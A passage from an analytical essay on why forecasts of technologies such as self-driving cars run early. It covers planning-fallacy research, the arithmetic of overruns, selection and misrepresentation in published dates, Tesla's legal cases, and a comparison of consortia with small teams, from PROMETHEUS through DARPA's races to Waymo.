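Memory doesn't explain the tutorial experiment very well. The students remembered finishing assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline. If they had applied that to the tutorial, they would have predicted about nine days, which would have been too pessimistic, but they predicted between five and six. The work took about an hour, so they spent nearly all of the time before finishing on other things. Misremembering an hour's work as fifty minutes wouldn't make anyone miss a date by a day. The two explanations may therefore apply to different errors, with memory affecting estimates of working time and attention to the plan affecting predicted dates, which are what technology forecasts are mostly about.

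People may also underestimate how long a task will take because they forget some of the steps. In 2004, Kruger and Evans asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take, and those who first listed everyone they were buying for gave longer estimates. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas found that the effect depends on which steps people are reminded of. When they asked 152 students in Italy how long it would take to format a dictionary entry, mentioning quick steps (the italics and bold type) led to shorter estimates than mentioning none. When students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date, mentioning an early step (taking off jogging clothes) led to longer estimates than mentioning a late one (putting on the chosen outfit). Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway had no effect.

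Breaking down a task doesn't reliably produce a longer estimate. An engineer who lists mainly the easy parts of a project could end up more optimistic than one who makes no list.

People may also underestimate a task because they enjoy expecting it to be easy. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, that pleasure can outweigh the average harm from planning badly. The model implies that paying people for accurate predictions should reduce the bias and paying them for speed should increase it, and earlier experiments found both effects. None of these explanations covers people who deliberately give a date they know is too early.

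### Small jobs and large ones

The planning fallacy is less universal than its fame suggests. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviewed studies of time prediction from psychology, engineering and management. Across all the tasks and projects, the two researchers found no general bias in either direction, as they explain in *Time Predictions* (2018). The typical error was 20 to 30%. Software professionals' predictions for small tasks were unbiased or too long, but for projects of at least 100 working hours the median overrun was about 20%.

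People also misjudge how long very short tasks take. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) used tasks lasting one to fifteen minutes. People tended to overestimate the length of tasks under two minutes and underestimate longer ones, both when predicting and when remembering.

Unexpected problems are more likely in large projects than in laboratory tasks, which have few. But chance alone can produce part of the pattern of overestimating short tasks and underestimating long ones. Suppose nine programmers do similar jobs and each estimates ten hours. By luck, three take seven hours, three take ten and three take thirteen. The estimates are right on average, but an analyst who sorts the jobs by how long they took will find that people overestimated the short ones by three hours and underestimated the long ones by three.

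The pattern reverses if the noise is in the estimates. If every job takes ten hours and programmers guess seven, ten or thirteen, the jobs with the largest estimates finish early and those with the smallest finish late. Analysts therefore need to say whether they measured a project's size by its estimate or by its outcome. If they select projects because they took over 100 hours, bad luck will account for some of the overrun.

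Sensible guessing has the same effect. Someone who can't tell long jobs from short ones should guess the average for all of them, and will then underestimate every long job and overestimate every short one. This could explain some of Roy and Christenfeld's result. However, these errors cancel out over a batch of jobs, so they can't explain why the thesis students were late on average.

### Why a plan made of likely steps runs late

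A project can overrun even when the estimate for each step is reasonable, because delays are usually larger than savings. A step can't take less than zero time, but there is no limit to how long it can take. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compare this to running a lap in the wind. Suppose a runner covers 100 metres in 20 seconds, at 5 metres a second. A headwind that cuts the speed to 4 metres a second adds 5 seconds, while a tailwind that raises it to 6 saves only 3.3, because the runner spends less time in the tailwind.

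Imagine a project whose steps must follow one another. Each step has a 60% chance of taking ten weeks, a 10% chance of taking eight, and a 30% chance of taking twenty. Ten weeks is the most likely duration, and a planner who writes down ten will have allowed enough time in 70% of cases. But the average duration is

0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.3 × 20 = 12.8 weeks.

| Steps | Planned weeks | Average actual weeks | Chance of finishing by the planned date |
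|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12.8 | 70% |
| 5 | 50 | 64 | 17% |
| 10 | 100 | 128 | 3% |
| 20 | 200 | 256 | 0.2% |

A planner who makes the best single guess for each step of a twenty-step project has almost no chance of finishing on time. The average overrun is 28% however many steps there are, but a shorter project is more likely to finish on time by luck.

The last column assumes that delays are independent. If one cause, such as a shortage of engineers, affected every step equally, the twenty-step project would finish by the planned date 70% of the time and take 400 weeks the other 30%. The average would still be 256 weeks.

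Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a real software project with 443 tasks. The estimates were too high for 215 tasks and too low for only 196, so a typical estimate was slightly cautious. But the whole project took 3,130 hours instead of the estimated 2,723, an overrun of 15%, because some tasks took four or five times as long as expected. They also cite a study of 4,000 software projects in which the median overrun was about zero and the mean was 107%.

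A planner can avoid this error by adding up average durations instead of the most likely ones. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, show that adding up other kinds of estimate can mislead professionals too. Adding up cautious estimates makes the total too high. Allowing twenty weeks for every step in the example would give a total of 400 weeks, which the project could never exceed and would almost never need.

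Work done in parallel can run late even if each part takes as long as expected on average. Suppose a robotaxi service starts work on its sensors, software, depot, insurance and permit at the same time, and each is equally likely to take eight, ten or twelve months, independently of the others. Each takes ten months on average. But the service can't open until the slowest is ready, so the chance that it opens within ten months is (2/3)⁵, or 13%, and the average wait is 11.7 months.

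The two effects can combine. If five of the earlier ten-week steps ran side by side, each with its 30% chance of taking twenty weeks, the average wait for all five to finish would be 18.3 weeks. This would be true even if nobody were overconfident about any single step.

### From weeks to decades

Buehler's students did fairly familiar work over days or months, and they knew that other people had finished similar work. None of these experiments involved an invention. Applying their results to a technology ten years away requires several inferences.

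This explanation assumes that forecasters are predicting their own work, which fits Elon Musk on Tesla's cars or General Motors on its robotaxis. The experts whom RAND surveyed in 1964 were often closer to observers, who were too pessimistic in Buehler's study. The three people in the self-driving industry whom Paul Christiano asked were also more sceptical than he was, although they were judging a whole field and not their own schedule.

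The claim that long-range forecasters ignore similar past cases is also an inference. The students had a record of such cases and disregarded it, but Kahneman and Tversky thought there was little if any relevant record for a question like when doctors will have an effective cure for leukaemia. They added that long-term forecasting always lacks direct data on outcomes, because those outcomes are in the future.

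Also, no one has shown experimentally what happens when the planner doesn't know all the steps. In 2012, nobody could have listed everything a robotaxi service would need. The missing steps presumably made forecasts too early, but Roy and Christenfeld found that people didn't underestimate how long novel tasks would take. Their result probably doesn't carry over to inventions, because in a laboratory the experimenter knows how to finish the task even if it is new to the volunteer.

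Any estimate of the error's size over a decade is also a guess, because Buehler's experiments don't show whether the percentage grows, shrinks or stays the same. The thesis students took 64% longer than they predicted, and the first public driverless rides took 60% longer than Sergey Brin had forecast, but the similarity is a coincidence. The overruns in Buehler's other groups ranged from 18% to 84%.

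Buehler and colleagues mention some projects with longer horizons. In 1871 British Columbia joined Canada on condition that a railway reach the west coast by 1881, but workers drove the last spike in 1885, four years late. In 1969 the mayor of Montreal promised a stadium with a retractable roof for the 1976 Olympics, but the roof wasn't in place until 1989, 13 years late. However, these are famous failures, and politicians may have understated the time to win approval.

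Over any period, adding up the likely duration of each step gives too early a date if delays are larger than the time saved when steps go well. Assuming that parallel parts will finish on schedule does the same if several parts have to be ready together. These errors explain an early forecast only if the forecaster made one of them, and outsiders usually can't check because public forecasts seldom list the steps.

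## How do money, publicity and selection affect published dates?

Planning errors can make one team's date too early. But published dates can be too early even when every team's estimate is unbiased, because the public hears mostly from the teams with the earliest dates.

### The earliest of ten honest estimates

Suppose a technology will take 12 years, and ten teams independently estimate how long. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 4 years, so about two thirds fall between 8 and 16 years. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The earliest estimate therefore averages

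12 − 1.54 × 4 ≈ 5.8 years.

Someone who heard only that estimate would expect the technology in less than half the time it will take, even though nobody was biased or dishonest. With three teams instead of ten, the earliest estimate would average 8.6 years, and with thirty it would average 3.8. Real estimates are less independent than this, because engineers read the same papers and talk to each other. If half the variance came from errors that all ten teams shared, the earliest estimate would average 7.6 years.

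Averaging all ten estimates would solve the problem, but teams with late estimates may never publish them. An engineer who expects the work to take 16 years has little reason to leave a job and found a company. Venture capital funds usually have to return their investors' money within about ten years, so they need companies that expect to finish sooner. A fund that backed every team with an estimate under ten years would back about three in ten teams, whose estimates would average 7.4 years.

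Journalists then choose among the dates they hear, and "driverless taxis in six years" makes a better headline than "driverless taxis in twelve years, give or take four". Some outlets also made their own forecasts. Gizmodo recalled in 2021 that Business Insider had predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, though not all of them fully autonomous.

Forecasts about AI show some evidence of these effects. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, public statements probably give earlier dates for human-level AI than surveys do, by less than a decade at the median. One suggested reason is that people are more likely to state a belief if they think others don't hold it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that people working on artificial general intelligence gave median dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers.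 Selection may not explain that whole gap, since part of it may reflect better knowledge of the subject.

Selection could explain why the best-known forecasters of 2015 were more optimistic than the insiders Paul Christiano spoke to. It doesn't explain why Elon Musk spent a decade giving dates that were always a year or two away. If his first date had been early only by chance, his later ones should have moved closer to everyone else's.

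### Strategic misrepresentation

Selection also gives people a reason to understate how long their work will take. If funders choose the team with the earliest date, a team that expects to take 12 years can compete by saying six. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, calls this strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits to get a project approved.

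In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and concluded that error could not explain the underestimates and that lying explained them best. They reasoned that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as planners learn, but most of the estimates were too low and the errors had not shrunk in decades. In a construction magazine, Flyvbjerg argued that the harm goes beyond overspending because good projects lose out to those "with better misrepresentation".

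This is an argument by elimination, and critics have proposed several explanations that it doesn't rule out. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that selection can produce the same pattern from unbiased predictions. Suppose a government considers many tunnels that would each cost $100 million, and its engineers are equally likely to estimate $80 million, $100 million or $120 million. If it builds only the tunnels estimated at $100 million or less, their estimates average $90 million, so they overrun by 11% on average. Nobody finds out that the estimates for the rejected tunnels were too high, because the government never builds them.

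Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, put more weight on changes of scope. A railway that gains two stations after approval will cost more, even if the planners priced the original line correctly. According to a commentary in Access Magazine, published within a year of the 2002 study, some people falsify numbers, but more often professionals sincerely believe their low estimates. Flyvbjerg later treated honest optimism as a cause alongside deception.

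Cost records can show that planners' errors run in one direction, but not what the planners believed. The case for deception is strongest where someone stood to gain from a low estimate and also had a higher one. Checking for deception in technology dates therefore means finding out what companies' engineers were telling each other.

### Expectations and the certainty trough

Sociologists who study technological expectations focus more on a forecast's effects than on its sincerity. In a 2006 review of this research, Mads Borup and three colleagues described how expectations attract investment, give a project legitimacy and coordinate people in different organisations. A carmaker that announces robotaxis for 2021 may persuade engineers to join, suppliers to develop sensors and legislators to rewrite traffic law. Its rivals may feel they need to announce a date too. Each of these responses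 makes the technology a little more likely, so the carmaker is partly trying to make its forecast come true by announcing it.

The people making such announcements are often not the ones doing the technical work. *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, describes how uncertainty varies with distance from the work. Engineers who built guidance systems knew how many assumptions lay behind an accuracy figure. People who were committed to the missiles but only used the figure were more confident in it. Supporters of rival weapons, such as bombers, were the most doubtful. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty at middle distance the "certainty trough".

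The graph is a sketch based on interviews and doesn't always fit other fields. Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, reported in 2005 that they were sometimes worse at spotting their models' weaknesses than scientists who used the results, perhaps because people can become attached to what they build.

Tesla is a good test because some of its engineers' private statements later became public. In January 2021, Musk said he was "highly confident" that a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. In March, officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked CJ Moore, a director of Tesla's Autopilot software, about such claims. One official wrote in a memo that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality per CJ", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021).

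Engadget's *Tesla told the California DMV Elon Musk exaggerated Full Self-Driving timeline* quotes more of the memo. Tesla was at Level 2, and reaching higher levels would require roughly one or two million miles between driver interactions. Tesla's staff said Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, and they couldn't say whether that rate would get the company to Level 5 by the end of the year.

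This fits the certainty trough, with Musk as the committed person one step from the work, and so do the three sceptical insiders in Christiano's account. But Tesla's staff also had a reason to sound modest, because California requires companies testing more highly automated cars to get a permit and report disengagements. And Anthony Levandowski and Chris Urmson were about as close to the work at Google as anyone, yet both gave optimistic dates in public. The evidence supports a gap between private and public dates at Tesla in 2021, but for the rest of the industry it consists of a few people's recollections.

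### Tesla's promises in court

Shareholders sued Tesla and Musk over statements made from 2019 to 2023 about the safety, abilities and timing of Tesla's driving software. A federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that she found most of the statements were too general to sue over, were not false when made, or were protected by a law covering companies' forward-looking statements. Tesla's lawyers had argued that some remarks about timing and safety were "mere puffing" that no reasonable investor would rely on, and Electrek reports that this argument succeeded.

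In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of shareholders' amended complaint. They held that at least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the shareholders had not adequately alleged that Musk didn't honestly believe them. Tesla had also repeatedly warned investors that the work might take longer than planned. The shareholders pointed out that Musk had sold many of his shares, but the judges noted that he sold after the bad news came out and needed cash to buy Twitter.

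The judges were deciding whether the complaint alleged enough for the case to continue. They did not find that Musk believed his dates, and no jury heard evidence on whether he did. In January 2026 they refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). A second group of investors has sued in Texas over the period from April 2023 to June 2025. Tesla asked the court in April to dismiss that suit as well (Ruscoe, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*, 2026). General Motors won a similar case over Cruise in February 2026, according to its lawyers (Paul, Weiss, *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action*, 2026).

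The California DMV was stricter, but it was judging how Tesla described cars already on sale. According to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. An administrative judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its wording before the sales suspension took effect.

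Tesla had already renamed its software "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla is also suing to overturn the decision, which it says unfairly portrays it as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

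Customers have had less success so far. Californian buyers say Tesla misled them by stating that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that they could not sue as a class, because they couldn't show that every buyer had seen the statement. The judges did not rule on whether the statement was false, and the case continues (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The buyers have asked the full court to review the ruling (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*). Two weeks after the ruling, a court in Seoul refused refunds to 88 Tesla owners because it found that the self-driving package had never promised driving without human involvement (Colliander, *Domstol*, 2026).

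An American company runs much less legal risk by saying its cars will drive themselves next year than by saying they already do. An optimistic date can help raise money immediately, while a missed one has cost Tesla and GM little in court beyond lawyers' fees. Tesla raised more than $2 billion from investors within weeks of Musk's million-robotaxi forecast in April 2019, though the timing doesn't prove that the forecast brought in the money.

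### Do ambitious dates speed up the work?

Defenders of ambitious dates say that such dates concentrate effort and attract funds that a realistic date would not. There is decent evidence that deadlines speed people up. The students in Buehler's experiments mostly met deadlines set by others, even though they finished later than they had predicted.

The self-driving industry grew out of a contest with a fixed date. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) describes the contest, in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of desert. In 2004 the best of 15 entries drove about 7 miles. DARPA doubled the prize, and a team from Stanford won in October 2005. Members of that team joined Google's self-driving project in 2009.

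The Pentagon saw the contest as a step towards making a third of its ground forces autonomous by 2015, a target it missed by a wide margin. The contest produced quick progress because entrants had a prize to win and a race day to prepare for, and it might have done so even without the 2015 target.

Tesla's Model 3 shows how hard it is to measure the effect of a company's own target. In 2017 Musk aimed to make 5,000 a week by the end of the year, although factory staff told him this was unreasonable, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021). Tesla reached that rate about six months late. It might have taken longer with a more realistic target, but there is no way to test this.

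The evidence about funding is weaker. Rinehart cites an estimate that investors had put at least $160 billion into autonomous vehicles by late 2022, and much of it arrived while companies were promising self-driving cars by 2020 or 2021. Low interest rates and the size of the potential market could have attracted much of that money without those promises. Some companies also stopped investing soon after the dates passed. Uber and Lyft gave up their self-driving units in 2020 and 2021, and Ford and Volkswagen abandoned Argo AI in 2022. A company that expects to need fifteen years of funding may do better with patient investors than with ones who expect a product in five.

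### Telling a target from a belief

A bet at stated odds is better evidence of belief than an announcement if the stake is large compared with what the speaker gains by sounding confident. Suppose a founder gives a date only a 20% chance but expects to raise $50 million by announcing it. A $1 million bet on that date at even odds would lose $600,000 on average, a small advertising expense compared with the $50 million. Christiano wasn't selling anything, so even his smaller bets are better evidence of what he thought.

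Internal plans and sworn testimony are usually more informative than public claims, but they tend to surface years later. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car apparently driving itself. In a deposition six years later, its software director Ashok Elluswamy said that the car had hit a fence during test runs, and that the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system" (Fortune, 2023). Anyone who had known this in 2016 would have taken the video as showing what Tesla intended to build.

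Outsiders can see some kinds of preparation much sooner. A company that expects to run driverless taxis next year needs permits, depots and remote staff this year. By August 2025, more than five years after Musk's date for a million robotaxis, Tesla had still not applied for California's approval of a vehicle with Level 3 automation or above, according to the legal blog post *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025).

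Contract terms can also show whether a seller believes its date. Tesla's *Motion to Compel and Stay Pending Arbitration and Motion to Dismiss* (2022) argued that failing to reach a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud. That may be good law, but it also gives customers reason to treat the goal as an aspiration. A seller that believed its date could offer a refund if it missed the date, and would expect to pay few refunds.

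## Do small specialist teams or large consortia judge and handle difficulty better?

Ford, GM and Tesla organised their self-driving work in different ways, and all three named dates that were too early. An organisation's form could still affect how well its members judge a technology's difficulty, how soon they can demonstrate it and whether they can finish a product. An organisation may be good at one of these and poor at another. A specialist team is a small group under one leadership that works full time on one technical problem. It might give an impressive demonstration without knowing how much work remains. In a consortium, independent organisations share the goals, money and decisions of one programme. They might foresee the obstacles but still fail to build anything.

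No study has randomly assigned technologies to small specialist teams or large consortia, so the evidence consists of a few histories and experiments on much smaller jobs. Governments tend to set up consortia for problems on which many parties must agree, while founders start small teams for problems they think a small team can solve.

### PROMETHEUS

In January 1986 Daimler-Benz was looking for partners in PROMETHEUS, the programme that later produced the VaMP car. The company's head of research believed that completely redesigning the traffic system could bring "virtually accident-free transport", according to Commercial Motor's *Mercedes invests in safety*. Thirteen companies took part, with about 600 scientists. Most accounts date the programme from 1986 or 1987 to 1994 or 1995. Three branches did industrial research on aids inside the car, links between cars, and links between cars and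 the road. Four others did basic research on artificial intelligence, chips, communication and traffic.

The usual figure for its budget is €749 million, which the University of Portsmouth's *European Eureka Project* attributes to the member states of EUREKA, a European research initiative. The university's share was £513,450, roughly a thousandth of the total. *15 Jahre EUREKA* (Beste, Kälke and Tschätsch, 2000), a German government brochure, gives a budget of over a billion marks, or more than €500 million, and reports that carmakers paid two thirds of it. The totals are compatible, but the accounts of who paid conflict. The brochure is probably the better source, since it comes from the ministry that paid 133 million marks of the public share.

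Small groups within PROMETHEUS produced its best autonomous driving. Each carmaker worked with a few research institutes on topics they chose themselves, and Daimler-Benz's partners included Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich. Dickmanns recalls that for the programme's first several years, senior managers in the industry did not regard autonomous driving as one of its goals. They accepted it in 1991, after demonstrations at Fiat's test site near Turin. In these, a seven-ton van using the Munich group's vision system kept its lane and followed a car at up to 60 km/h, stopping when the car stopped.

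For the final demonstration, near Paris in October 1994, Daimler-Benz and the Munich group each fitted out a second-hand Mercedes saloon. The two cars drove more than 1,000 km on motorways at up to 130 km/h and changed lanes once the safety driver had agreed. Once, a car was pulling out to pass a bus when the bus pulled out too. The car slowed, followed the bus in the middle lane, and requested permission for another lane change. Dickmanns reports that these were the only vehicles in the programme that could drive themselves by machine vision in three-lane public traffic, and that they could do so only in favourable light.

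The programme's commercial results were mostly driver aids. By 2000, according to Beste and colleagues, some luxury cars had cruise control that kept a safe distance, and a lane-departure warning for commercial vehicles was almost ready. Night-vision equipment had proved too complicated to mass-produce. Mercedes-Benz's *The Prometheus Project* (2016) also traces automatic emergency braking and navigation systems to the programme, though the company has some reason to overstate the connection.

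Some researchers wanted to pursue autonomy further than their sponsors did. According to CAISOR's *Prometheus Project* (2005), a Swedish group joined to work on autonomy but largely withdrew after the directors of the Swedish branch turned to very short-term goals halfway through.

PROMETHEUS is weak evidence of how well a consortium forecasts, because it set no well-known date for driverless cars. *Prometheus* (1994), published as the project ended, reported that the thirteen companies considered the project a success but that decisions on how to apply its tools "have still to be taken". The project failed to achieve "virtually accident-free transport" but did rather well at producing useful parts for ordinary cars.

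### The automated highway consortium

The American programme had much firmer dates. In 1991 Congress told the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle, and to have the first automated road or test track running by 1997. The department took this to mean a demonstration, and also set itself the larger task of choosing, building and testing a preferred design for a national system by 2002. The fullest account is the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), a review by a committee of outside experts.

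The department first funded a year of studies on possible problems. None of them questioned the aim, and one finding was that there appeared to be "no insurmountable institutional or societal barriers". The department then invited bids from consortia, received two, and chose the one led by General Motors, largely because it had a range of prominent members.

The National Automated Highway System Consortium began work in autumn 1994 with nine core members: General Motors, the electronics firms Delco and Hughes, the defence company Lockheed Martin, the engineering firms Bechtel and Parsons Brinckerhoff, California's transport department, Carnegie Mellon University, and a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 125 other organisations joined as associates. The US Department of Transportation planned to pay about $20 million a year for seven years, and members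 were to pay at least a fifth of the cost.

An oversight committee made most major decisions about direction and money, and it had to reach consensus. It included a manager from each core member, nine people chosen by the associates, and a representative of the department.

Microwave Journal's *Intelligent Transportation Systems* described the consortium's vision under the heading "The World of 2002". Cars would travel twelve feet apart at 100 mph while their occupants read e-mail or slept. Government Technology's *Where the Research Meets the Road* gave 2020 as the date for public use and attributed that goal to the 1991 Act. The section of the Act that created the programme gives only the date 1997.

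The consortium met the 1997 deadline, demonstrating automated vehicles that August on 7.6 miles of car-pool lanes near San Diego, separated from other traffic by concrete barriers. Eight Buicks drove in close formation along a line of magnets in the road. Carnegie Mellon and Houston's transit authority showed cars and buses that relied on their own sensors, and a team from Ohio State University used radar-reflective tape. About 2,000 people took rides.

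The demonstration worked well enough to change people's forecasts. *First International Workshop on Vehicle-Highway Automation* (Bishop, 1997) records a meeting held immediately afterwards. Dick Bishop, who managed the programme for the government, suggested 2005 for full automation in a designated lane, though no such lane opened that year. He said he would not have given that date before the demonstration, but now thought it "a definite possibility".

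Others at the meeting were more careful. Steven Shladover, a highway automation researcher, warned against minimising the difficulty of the software, including the difficulty of building a system before 2005 that could detect pedestrians. Ulf Palmquist, speaking about the European carmakers, said full automation was further away than their product planners were looking.

The most optimistic remark probably came from outside the consortium. Min-Hong Han, from Korea, showed a video of a car driving at 100 km/h on a busy motorway with nobody in the front seats. A speaker, apparently Han, later called the dates under discussion meaningless because the technology already existed and only manufacturers and consumers still had to act. The first driverless taxi service open to the American public started 23 years later.

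In December 1997, four months after the demonstration, the department announced that it would withdraw its funding. It was short of research money and wanted to concentrate on safety aids that could reach the market sooner, such as collision warnings. The consortium never chose a preferred design.

### What the 1998 review found

The Transportation Research Board's committee agreed with the decision to stop. It called the mission "overly optimistic" and concluded that seven years was too short to choose a preferred system, given the technical, social and institutional problems. But it said that arguably no restructuring of the consortium would have made the mission more achievable.

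The committee still thought that the way the consortium was set up had done harm, mainly because the department had asked it both to evaluate automated highways and to promote them. In the consortium's own models, automated cars mixed with ordinary traffic would add little capacity, while platoons in dedicated lanes could carry up to 11,000 vehicles an hour per lane, five times the figure for human drivers. But state officials doubted that they could pay for dedicated lanes or defend them politically, so the consortium hesitated to drop the mixed-traffic option. The consortium also reported that experts at a workshop had expected minimal effects on land use, but the committee couldn't find that conclusion in the workshop's draft report.

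Consensus made it hard to change course. The members had fixed budgets and a plan built around choosing one system, so they responded slowly when the department's priorities shifted. Federal funding fell short in two of the three years. The demonstration took about 15% of all spending, and the committee thought it had distracted the consortium from harder questions.

Bishop and Lay had defended this arrangement in February 1997 in *Where the Rubber Consorts with the Road*. They wrote that "the consortium approach is working" and described a productive partnership despite unstable funding. They argued that automated highways required carmakers and road builders to cooperate, and that contributions from many parties were improving the goals. They had a point, if the standard is getting rival industries to work together. The San Diego demonstration happened on time, and the committee itself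 called the consortium "bold and innovative" and recommended more partnerships between government and industry.

The review has limits. The department was already planning to change direction when it commissioned the review, and the committee had little time and did not assess the technical work in detail. Cheon's *An Overview of Automated Highway Systems (AHS)* (2003) reached similar conclusions but relied heavily on the review, so it adds little independent support. It does explain why agreement was so hard. Nobody had a clear enough picture of the future technology to say what its social and economic effects would be, which left the parties little to agree on.

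Choosing a standard early could have been worse than not choosing one. Jim Rillings, who managed the consortium, told Government Technology that cameras had been less reliable at San Diego than magnetic markers. On that evidence, a committee choosing a standard in 2000 might reasonably have favoured magnets, and states might have spent years putting them into roads, though today's robotaxis don't need them.

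### Three races

The Pentagon agency DARPA paid for results in its desert races instead of choosing a design. According to DARPA (2014), the best vehicle in 2004 covered only about 7 miles, but in 2005 five of the 195 teams that entered completed a 132-mile course. Stanford's car won in just under seven hours, averaging 19 mph. New Atlas reported that one of the five, an eight-ton truck, finished a day later, outside the ten-hour limit.

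In DARPA's November 2007 contest, driverless vehicles had to merge, park and cross intersections on a closed air force base, among other robots and cars with human drivers. DARPA received 89 applications and invited 35 teams to the qualifying event. Six vehicles finished the final, and the winner, from Carnegie Mellon, took just over four hours.

The win came more than four years earlier than at least one informed observer had expected. Defense Industry Daily's *Drivers NOT Wanted* had not expected to report a winner in the desert before 2010, so the signed error is below −4 years.

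The races are the best evidence that small teams can reach a demonstration quickly, but they don't show that a typical small team will. Only 2.6% of the 2005 entrants finished. If each of 195 teams had a 2.5% chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would finish was

1 − 0.975¹⁹⁵ ≈ 99%.

A sponsor who could fund only one of these teams, without knowing which was best, would probably have been disappointed. The fair comparison is therefore between a consortium and an entire contest, in which most of the many entrants failed at their own expense.

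The tasks also differed. DARPA's teams had to drive a course, while the highway consortium was supposed to find a system that dozens of state governments, carmakers and insurers would accept. A race could not have settled which system they would accept.

The small teams and the consortia also drew on similar people. Carnegie Mellon and General Motors had both belonged to the highway consortium, and both contributed to the winning car of 2007. In Europe, Dickmanns's specialists did their best-known work inside PROMETHEUS. Having a small group with control of its own vehicle and a clear test to pass seems to have helped, whether or not the group belonged to a larger project.

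### Google's ten routes

Google's project began in 2009 with about fifteen engineers, several of them veterans of the races. The founders asked them to drive 100,000 miles on public roads, and to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a human taking over. They did both in under two years.

The second goal was a weak test of reliability because the team could try a route again after a failure. Suppose a car needed help at random, once every 50 miles on average. It would complete a 100-mile route with probability e⁻², or 13.5%, so the team would need an average of about 7.4 attempts per route, or 74 for all ten. That is less than 7,400 miles of driving, and the cars had driven 140,000 by October 2010, so even a car this unreliable could have passed quite easily. Google's car may have been much better, but we can't tell that from the ten routes alone.

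The goals suited a new team because they forced the engineers to cope with city streets, bridges and mountain roads early, but they were a poor guide to when a product would be ready. Sergey Brin made his five-year forecast two years after the team finished the routes. We can't tell how far this success influenced him, but it would have been natural to assume that a team that had done so much in two years would need only a few more.

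Small teams' quick successes probably misled people about the remaining work. Observers who thought of the demonstration and the product as one achievement called "self-driving" could be too pessimistic about the demonstration and then too optimistic about the product. But the San Diego demonstration, which came from a consortium, had the same effect on Bishop, so a good demonstration seems to shorten forecasts whoever gives it.

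### The company alliances

Starting in 2016, carmakers formed alliances to share the cost of self-driving technology. Three of the best known ended before establishing a lasting service.

Ford committed $1 billion in 2017 to Argo AI, a start-up whose founders had worked at Google and Uber. Volkswagen agreed in 2019 to contribute $2.6 billion, including a subsidiary valued at $1.6 billion, so that both carmakers could share a driving system and its cost. The companies shut Argo down in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off.

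BMW and Daimler announced in 2019 that about 1,200 specialists would work together on systems for motorways and parking, which would reach private buyers from 2024. They suspended the work in June 2020, less than a year after signing the contract. According to the companies, they could not hold detailed technical discussions until they had signed, and they concluded from those discussions that a shared platform would be too expensive in the economic conditions of the time. They had therefore announced the 2024 date before their experts could discuss the work in detail.

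General Motors bought Cruise in 2016. Honda agreed in 2018 to contribute $2.75 billion to Cruise over twelve years and to help design a vehicle without a steering wheel. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another car, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

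Only the agreement between BMW and Daimler was much like a consortium. Argo and Cruise each had one leadership and a full-time staff working on one problem, so in most ways they were specialist teams that had grown large. They were vulnerable because the carmakers that owned them had other uses for the money and could leave when the product took longer than expected.

Waymo has also grown far beyond Google's original fifteen engineers, to about 2,500 employees by early 2023. It works with many other companies, including Jaguar, which has supplied cars, and Uber, which sends it passengers in Austin and Atlanta. But Waymo controls the driving system and decides when it is ready, so its partners don't have to agree on the design. This arrangement has worked better than the alliances did, although it is a single success and Waymo had a very rich parent company that kept funding it.

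### Why doubling a team doesn't halve the time

Larger groups lose time to coordination. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system (and is not the roboticist Rodney Brooks), explained one reason in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone in a team of *n* people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of links is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

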